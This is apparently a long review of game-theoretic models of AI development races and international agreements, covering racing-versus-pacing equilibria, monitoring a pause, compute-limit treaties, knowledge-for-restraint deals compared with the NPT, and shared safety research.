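At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. Slowing to the pace of the threshold therefore costs a firm (1 − g)α of profit growth if its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows down as well, the cost is only (1 − g)(α − β), because the firm loses less business to the rival's progress. In exchange, a firm that stays on the threshold avoids adding the hazard. When the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, these two costs are the cut-offs between three regions:

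- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If the hazard is between the cut-offs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4 a year, safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The cut-offs are then 10 and 30 percent a year. The table gives the value of each path to a firm that starts on the threshold, as a multiple of its current yearly profit.

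| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 6.7 | racing |
| 20% a year | 4.0 | 6.7 | racing and pacing |
| 40% a year | 2.2 | 6.7 | pacing |

At a hazard of 20 percent, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone if the other is set on racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own cases, a firm with a small lead slows down until a rival set on racing catches up, and it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The firms are in much the same position as the two friends choosing a coffee shop, so a credible public statement that both intend to slow down might be enough to get them to do it.

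Whether firms pause also depends on how far above the threshold they already are. At a hazard of 20 percent, two evenly matched firms in this example will pause to let safety catch up only if the wait is about two years or less, which means they are at most one year of full-speed progress above the threshold. If the wait is longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and would face the hazard during the wait anyway. So the longer firms race before they consider restraint, the less likely they are to choose it.

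Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cut-offs would fall to 5 and 15 percent, and at a hazard of 20 percent pacing would be an equilibrium but racing would not. This result assumes that the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because racing firms then take a long time to get far above the threshold and the danger stays small for years.

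Firms can also hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a fixed lag between finishing a system and deploying it, and a rival sees the system only when it is deployed. A firm that stops pacing can race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it gains even if its rival then starts racing too. In the example, firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to 3.6 years when the hazard is 20 percent, but only about eight months when it is 12 percent. Above 30 percent, no lag is long enough to prevent pacing. They suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their internal progress.

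### How much a common rule would change

Gan's model of three competing companies gives less reason to hope for voluntary restraint. In the model, racing through the takeoff period in 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6 percent. A rule that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would still lower it to 47 percent.

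Gan then removes the two main forces behind the race one at a time. One is that companies compete for the commercial prize, and the other is that each company ignores two thirds of the danger it adds.

| What the companies face | Share of compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
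| A common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the contest alone achieves about 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. If each company already counted all the danger it added, ending the contest would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the contest and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

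The contest clearly matters in this model, but its exact share is not very reliable. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then set how much arriving early helps a company win so that the model would produce that figure. With the same settings, two companies would put in 11 percent of their compute and run a 53 percent risk. Four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk.

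One company can do little by itself. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again.

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to each other, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and respond. Real companies do respond, so Gan probably understates how much restraint they could manage on their own. But restraint is harder for real companies because there are more than two of them and they keep their newest systems private.

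Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing, however large it is. Tan compares deploying a powerful system first with letting a rival do so. The risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose deployment costs 1, has an even chance of being safe and wins the whole prize if it is. Deploying first is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 2. But if each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region" because both countries rush to deploy although each expects to lose by it.

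The argument depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system if the first country does not. If one country's waiting led the other to wait too, both would have longer for safety research, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan is therefore describing the last stage of a race in which neither side expects the other to hold back. That stage is still a serious problem for a treaty. Tan expects verification to slow development but leave each country tempted to break out near the end.

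### Monitoring a pause between two countries

Gan's model of an agreement assigns a value to preventing a breakout. It uses the same payoffs as before. Each side gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Suppose one country advances in secret. If inspectors discover this within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. If they discover it too late, the cheat gets 3.2. With a probability p of discovery in time, a country has no reason to cheat when:

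2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2

This holds when p is at least 32 percent, so inspections can deter breakouts even if they miss two in three. The other country must also be willing to restart, and here it is, because it gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

The chance of discovery depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how long the response window is. Let m be the rate per month at which inspectors would discover a breakout, and w the window in months. They discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires:

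m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

In Gan's example, the follower's window for a breakout is the time it needs to catch up with the halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. The countries then need a detection rate of 0.032 a month, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, or 0.86 at that rate. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. This limits the monitoring rate to 0.056, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

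These conditions make the agreement possible but do not guarantee it. Racing by both countries remains an equilibrium even after they sign. Monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout would still let 68 percent of attempts succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, over three times what it gains from the pause. Whether a government finds 32 percent detection adequate might depend on whether it trusts its rival to calculate this way.

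### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The gap in capability stays fixed, but a country that breaks the limit later has more compute to close it. The other country then has less time to respond, so inspectors have to work faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
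|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, each country's payoff after paying for monitoring falls to 1.0, the same as it could get by racing. After that, enough monitoring is still technically possible, but neither country would agree to pay for it. Gan varies the example to see what changes this date.

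| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cannot start |
| The other country takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
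| Copying supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | cannot start |

With cheap monitoring, the pause can hold until month 31.8, because by then its scheduled end at month 36 is too close for a breakout to succeed. Verified safety research in both countries would also prolong the pause. The window shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so by the same formulas, a limit on new chips would keep it open.

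Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in capability, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, although halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at the start. If the two countries are level in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. The pause can then work only if a small lead is not decisive. It can hold until month 12.4 if deciding the contest takes a 12-month lead, but it cannot start if a six-month lead is enough.

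Gan's example treats even a brief lead by the follower as decisive, which may be too pessimistic. In the full model, a leader that paused for the whole 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about finishing first could therefore worry less about the window. But a temporary lead could matter a great deal if the follower used it, for example, to attack the leader's computers.

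The risk of catastrophe that frightens both countries into signing a pause could also make them unwilling to enforce it. The payoffs assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while Gan's takeoff model puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent, a country that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause eventually makes racing less deadly and the threat believable again. With these risks, monitoring can support the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

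### What a treaty would limit

Capability is harder to measure in practice than in a formal model, so the most detailed draft treaty limits the computing used for training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

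This limit is strict enough that it would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the data centres that hold them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Tracking is feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and only a few factories make them.

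The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit in late 2026 would match one trained on 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year earlier, close to the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Without the ban, within a few years the limit would allow systems it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

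The AI Futures Project would let development go much further before stopping it. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. According to Gan's summary of the checks, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Researchers also work in the open. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will cut corners.

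A five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's example can support. But Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause, during which the two countries could make monitoring cheaper and practise responding quickly. Whether that would be enough depends on how close they are by 2035.

Pausing at such a high level would also be harder to verify. Barnett (2026), also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model can do AI research itself, a country could make progress in secret without a large training run, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Deleting the model would not help much, because its weights fit into about a terabyte and nobody can prove that no copy remains. Barnett and Scher's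 group therefore wants to stop before anyone builds such a system. That would be easier to verify, but governments would have to act while the danger is less obvious and the benefits they would give up are larger.

### How a limit would end

Countries may hesitate to sign a limit if they cannot see how it would end. Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed limit once researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a cautious, globally monitored project can take over development. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

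In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms and environmental treaties for precedents and found that none named an achievement that would end the treaty. Most specified only how a country could leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the need to defend itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not accept that it has left.

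A good condition for lifting the limit would track the danger and be easy to check, but Finke finds that these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months of the limit preparing to advance quickly once it ends. A period without AI accidents seems more relevant, but it would be weak evidence of what would happen without the limit, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. A panel of safety experts could judge the danger better, though governments may not want to be bound by its verdict.

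Finke recommends restricting AI first and settling the exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to go further. If the parties could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Deferring the exit conditions makes the agreement easier to sign, but it gives the most impatient party a strong position after five years, since that party can end the limits by refusing to agree.

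A country could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would therefore have time to react if a country outside the agreement started building one. Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

### Hidden programmes, secrets and lost benefits

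The most obvious objection to any of these treaties is that a country could cheat undetected. Barnett writes that a government could buy smuggled chips, hide chips in military data centres, or stockpile them before the treaty began. Inspectors might find most of the world's chips and still miss enough for a large training run. Research is even harder to inspect, because a country has to show that a secret programme does not exist.

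In reply, Barnett notes that a few large data centres currently hold the vast majority of AI computing power. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records can help reveal others, and rivals might notice if well-known researchers disappeared into a secret programme. These methods would probably catch a large programme but could miss a small one. They should also work better now than later, because chips are spreading and better training methods need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason not to wait for clearer signs of danger.

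Inspections may also threaten a country's security. Gan mentions an argument by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because a country open enough to prove its compliance may also expose its weaknesses. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could learn where a country keeps its military computers and what it uses them for. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring, not this loss of secrecy. If each country also lost 0.3 from reduced secrecy, a fifth of what it gains from the pause, support would end after about 12 months instead of 18.9 by Gan's formulas.

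Supporters of inspection point to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than computations, and the same AI chips may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. Scher and colleagues want chips to have built-in devices that could show what kind of work the chips are doing, so that inspectors could visit less often. Such devices are at an early stage, and inspectors would need physical access until the devices can withstand tampering by a government.

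A limit also delays the benefits that better AI could bring, such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead, but think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people can enjoy the abundance AI brings only if they avoid the risks. That is a good answer if development resumes after a few years, but a weaker one if the halt lasts decades, because many people alive today would never see the benefits.

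Lost benefits also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's payoffs, pausing lowers each country's payoff by only 0.2. If delayed medicines and slower growth raised that loss to 0.45, the pause in the example could not start, because each country would gain less from keeping to it and more from cheating. A treaty that lets people keep using today's AI and allows safe medical systems therefore sacrifices fewer benefits and is easier to enforce.

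## Trading knowledge for restraint

The country with the best AI can partly compensate a rival for holding back its AI development. It could teach the rival the methods behind its own older systems, and in return the rival would stop trying to build more powerful ones. The rival would get better AI without paying for the research, and the leader would no longer have to fear losing its lead.

This arrangement would differ from a pooling agreement because the leader would share capability as well as safety knowledge, and the follower would stop its own research. It would also differ from a joint pause, since the leader could carry on at full speed. If the leader instead paid the follower to stop, the follower would keep falling further behind, and the leader would have less and less reason to keep paying.

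### How the exchange works

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model this exchange between two states. Their title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not making bombs. Each period of the model has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states equally.
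3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gets a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.
4. If the race goes on, the state with more discoveries can share some of them. The other state can use them without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested them.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. If only one state knows about a discovery, that state gets its full value in every period, and if two states know about it, each gets half.

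Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so its lead stays the same. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower does any research, both race from then on. The leader may keep the final, transformative discovery to itself.

Both sides suffer fewer accidents because only one is doing research. The leader is also certain to win. The follower gets a steady supply of tested technology for free, but it has to accept losing the race.

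### Why only a gap of two works

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier is transformative. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. When a state does research, the risk of accidents lowers each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. Payoffs lose 5 percent of their value for every period of delay.

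The table shows whether each state does better by keeping to the deal or by starting a race, depending on how many discoveries the follower is behind. A positive number means that the state does better by keeping to the deal. The figures follow from the paper's settings.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
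| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 |

A follower one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, but one that is two discoveries behind prefers the free technology.

The leader must decide whether to share when it has just made a discovery and owes the follower an older one. Sharing the older discovery permanently gives up half its value, a loss of 8.55. Avoiding a race is worth 9.35 to the leader when the follower is two discoveries behind, so it shares. If the follower is three behind, avoiding a race is worth only 8.05, so the leader keeps the older discovery to itself and lets the race begin.

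Lower stakes can make the deal impossible. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse, because it has less to fear from a race and so no reason to share. In Gan's game between two countries, by contrast, caring less about control removed the temptation to race.

### When the gap has to be large

The follower in that example would go on racing however far behind it was, because ordinary discoveries pay for themselves. A period of research costs it 1.25, including the harm it suffers from its own accidents, and brings in 3.42 on average. If discoveries were worth less, a follower with little hope of winning would give up. Changing only their value gives four cases:

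| Value of an ordinary discovery per period | What can prevent a race |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | A large gap, at which the follower gives up even if the leader shares nothing |
| 0.33 to 0.5 | A deal at any gap of two or more |
| 0.5 to 1.03 | A deal, but only if the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Above 1.03 | No deal of this kind |

When a discovery is worth between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader shares no matter how far ahead it is, mainly to stop the follower from causing accidents. Above 0.5, the leader loses too much by sharing, unless the follower might also overtake it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

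Nobody can count how many discoveries separate two real AI programmes, so the exact thresholds can't guide policy. But ordinary advances in AI are already useful in business and defence, which suggests that a large lead alone won't persuade a rival to stop. A follower that wants a good deal should therefore negotiate while it is still a threat.

### Why sharing can work where money fails

With no court to enforce the deal, a follower could take a single large payment and keep racing. If the payments are regular instead, the leader goes on making discoveries while the follower makes none, so the leader has less to fear and is willing to pay less. In the example, a follower that starts two discoveries behind has a 24 percent chance of winning a race, but only an 8 percent chance after the leader makes three more.

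Suppose the follower would give up for good once it was six discoveries behind. The leader could then stop keeping its side of the deal without starting a race. The follower would expect this, so it would resume racing at a gap of five, while it still had some chance. The leader would expect that in turn and stop keeping its side at a gap of four. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two sides never make the deal.

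Sharing avoids this because it keeps the gap between leader and follower from growing. The follower's threat to resume the race is as strong after ten discoveries as it was at the start, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

Stafford and Trager find cases where only sharing knowledge works, cases where only money works, and cases where both do. Money tends to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off, because the follower can tell roughly when the payments will end. One advantage of money is that a follower that has fallen far behind is less likely to rejoin the race when something unexpected happens.

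The leader could instead let the follower use its best models over the internet. This is closer to paying the follower money than to sharing knowledge, because the follower would benefit from the models without learning how to build them.

### Cheating in secret

Stafford and Trager also consider a follower that can do research in secret. It cannot openly use what it learns, and an accident would expose it. Some followers would still cheat, so the leader would refuse to deal with them. Others would keep the deal because they already receive technology for free and secret research is expensive. A deal is more likely to survive if transformative AI is far away, or if accidents are likely or would be very harmful.

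In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to share one discovery on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has made a new one. This can also work, but after a long run of bad luck the leader may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating. In each version only one side can hide what it is doing, and a deal would be harder if both states could.

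### What the model leaves out

The deal does little to slow the leader. In the example, transformative AI takes 25 periods on average under the deal, and a race would produce it sooner only when the two states were evenly matched. The deal halves the rate of accidents because one state stops its research, but it adds little time to study the dangers.

The model also leaves out investment in safety and the possibility that transformative AI itself causes a catastrophe. Stafford and Trager expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners. That is reasonable, but the leader would still have to choose to use its advantage to improve safety. A follower that fears losing control of AI more than losing the race should also ask for a limit on the leader.

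The follower also cannot copy anything without permission. A follower that relied heavily on copying, as in Gan's takeoff example, would get much of the leader's older technology anyway, so the leader would have to offer the newer secrets it least wants to share.

### The nuclear bargain

The closest real example of trading knowledge for restraint is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to help other members acquire peaceful nuclear technology. The other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors check that they comply.

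The offer of help came late in the negotiations. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty whose only aim was to stop weapons technology from spreading. Other states objected that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". In 1958, American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers badly wanted them to sign. Under the final text, inspections must not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and members commit to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

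Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some states were close enough to a bomb to make the superpowers offer something, and most were far enough from one to accept. They also report an objection from the scholar Dane Swango, who points out that the United States ratified the treaty without committing itself to help members, and that it helped some non-members. They reply that the promise of help was still essential in persuading others to sign. Protection by a nuclear-armed ally mattered too, because it made a country's own bomb less necessary.

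### Whether the bargain restrained anyone

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. Only nine have them today, although about 40 could build them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has followed North Korea out of the treaty, and that none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to its safeguards. But a country that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing, so this record does not prove that the treaty held anyone back. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that statistical studies disagree about whether it did.

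There is better evidence that the offer of technology persuaded countries to join agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers would help only countries that had joined. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) studied how governments decided whether to join and found that access to nuclear technology was an effective inducement. Joining makes a later weapons programme harder to pursue, though it is not the same as abandoning one.

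Civilian nuclear help may also have spread the ability to make weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the risk. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought civilian help, which would explain part of this pattern. Stafford and Trager note that Fuhrmann also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

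*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines power reactors instead of agreements. In any given year, a country with a working reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for a country without one. When reactors under construction are also counted, the countries with reactors have the higher chance, 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent, but that difference is not statistically significant after controlling for wealth and industry. Weapons programmes are so rare that these tests could miss a real effect.

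Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor, so they may have gained knowledge without coming to depend on a supplier. Countries with power stations usually depend on one. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country caught making weapons could lose its fuel supply. Reactors also give foreign intelligence agencies something to watch, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide.

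A follower that learns an AI training method keeps it after the deal ends, just as it would keep the knowledge of a trained scientist. Access to chips, or to a model on the leader's computers, is more like reactor fuel because the leader can cut it off. A good deal might include both, since sharing knowledge gives the leader a reason to keep its promise and dependence on supplies gives the follower a reason to keep its own.

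Dependence does not stop a country that hides its whole programme. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then, according to Miller, it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Iraq secretly acquired uranium enrichment technology in the 1980s, while American intelligence expected it to need a large foreign reactor.

The bargain also weakens when a country can get the same technology elsewhere. In *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2020) warn that China and Russia supply nuclear technology with fewer conditions, which reduces American influence. An American offer of AI would face similar competition from Chinese models that anyone can download.

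Members are also unhappy with the nuclear powers' progress on disarmament. The New START treaty, which limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported. In May, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) described a dispute over Iran, which has not let inspectors into nuclear sites that the United States bombed in 2025. Yet few members have responded to the lack of disarmament by seeking a bomb. In the model, the leader keeps its word because the follower would otherwise resume the race, but most NPT members pose no such threat.

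### What AI leaders might offer

Most recent proposals for AI offer chips, access or money instead of research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met an international agency's safeguards. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis write that countries could share resources, access to AI, and profits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that such offers could attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI. If the United States and China both made trade depend on joining an agreement, other countries would have a powerful reason to sign.

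These offers suit countries with little chance of building the most powerful systems themselves. China would have much more to give up. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give competitors specialised AI models mainly useful for defence. In return, the competitors would credibly commit to stop some high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models. The United States could also provide models one to three generations behind its best, and run them on its own computers so it could withdraw them at any time.

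Being able to withdraw access protects the leader, but it makes the offer less reliable for a follower that has given up its own programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which would change the balance of power between the two countries. For example, China might demand a say in how the United States uses its most advanced models. The two countries could also proceed in small, reversible steps. China could halt its programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States broke its promises. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, the threat to restart would weaken as the American lead grew, unless the United States also shared enough knowledge for China to remain able to catch up.

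Even this may not be enough near the end of the race. If AI could make the leader strong enough to break any agreement with little penalty, the follower might refuse a deal that would otherwise benefit both. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower accepts its loss when the leader reaches transformative AI. A real government would probably want a guaranteed share of control before then, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* leaves open how anyone could make such a guarantee credible.

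## The two agreements compared, alone and together

Gan's model of two countries can compare sharing and restraint by the chance of a catastrophe under each. Its probabilities describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan takes the central figure from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The differences between policies are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

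The follower again starts six months behind and copies much of the leader's capability. It builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate.

### When the danger ends

Gan runs the scenario under two rules, which could be called first-finish and both-finish. Under the first-finish rule, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one completes the takeoff period. The winner might, for example, use its AI to protect everyone from the other country's systems. Under the both-finish rule, each country's programme stays dangerous until that country completes the period itself.

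Gan's baseline, the first-finish rule, is optimistic because the winner would have to contain a rival state's AI programme, and trying to do that by force could start a war. The both-finish rule is less optimistic, but it still assumes that a country's own systems stop being dangerous once that country finishes.

### Sharing, pausing and doing both

The table gives the chance of catastrophe for three policies. With sharing, the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own research. The 13 percent in the last row does not appear in Gan's paper but follows from its formulas.

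| What the countries do | First-finish rule | Both-finish rule | Both-finish rule, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% | 47% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% | 13% |

Sharing safety research without limiting capabilities achieves little. In a full-speed race, it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. The follower then knows as much about safety as the leader, but the leader still has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total would be 75 percent under either rule even if the follower were perfectly safe.

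In this simulation, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. If the leader also adopted half of the follower's discoveries, and all of them were new to it, its knowledge would grow a quarter faster. That would lower the leader's risk at full speed from 75 to 63 percent, based on figures in Gan's companion paper on companies, which uses the same takeoff model. Sharing knowledge in both directions is therefore better, but the race remains very dangerous.

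Sharing reduces the risk of catastrophe much more when the leader pauses capability research. During the pause, the leader moves that compute into safety research and learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual. If the follower adopts half of that progress, the chance of catastrophe falls from 94 to 47 percent. The leader can reduce the risk further by slowing down throughout. If it puts 7.7 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, it finishes a year later than at full speed, and sharing lowers the risk from 90 to 35 percent.

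Restraint without sharing looks very effective under the first-finish rule. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 percent. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent and a 36-month pause to about 2 percent. The leader gets almost as much protection by pausing alone for 12 months, but the follower catches up by the end of that time, whereas a mutual pause preserves the lead.

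Under the both-finish rule, the same 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the two countries end it with very different amounts of safety knowledge. By Gan's formulas, the leader has learned enough to cut its hazard at any level of capability to about 1 percent of what it would otherwise be, while the follower has cut its own only to about 36 percent. The leader then finishes fairly safely, but the follower enters the most dangerous stage badly prepared. Adding sharing to the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 13 percent, far below what either agreement achieves alone.

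The follower could also do its own safety research. If it did so at the leader's normal rate, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent.

Restraint by one country can increase the risk of catastrophe if it comes at the wrong time. When Gan ignores the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent under the first-finish rule. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the less careful follower time to reach the same level.

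### Safety research as a treaty term

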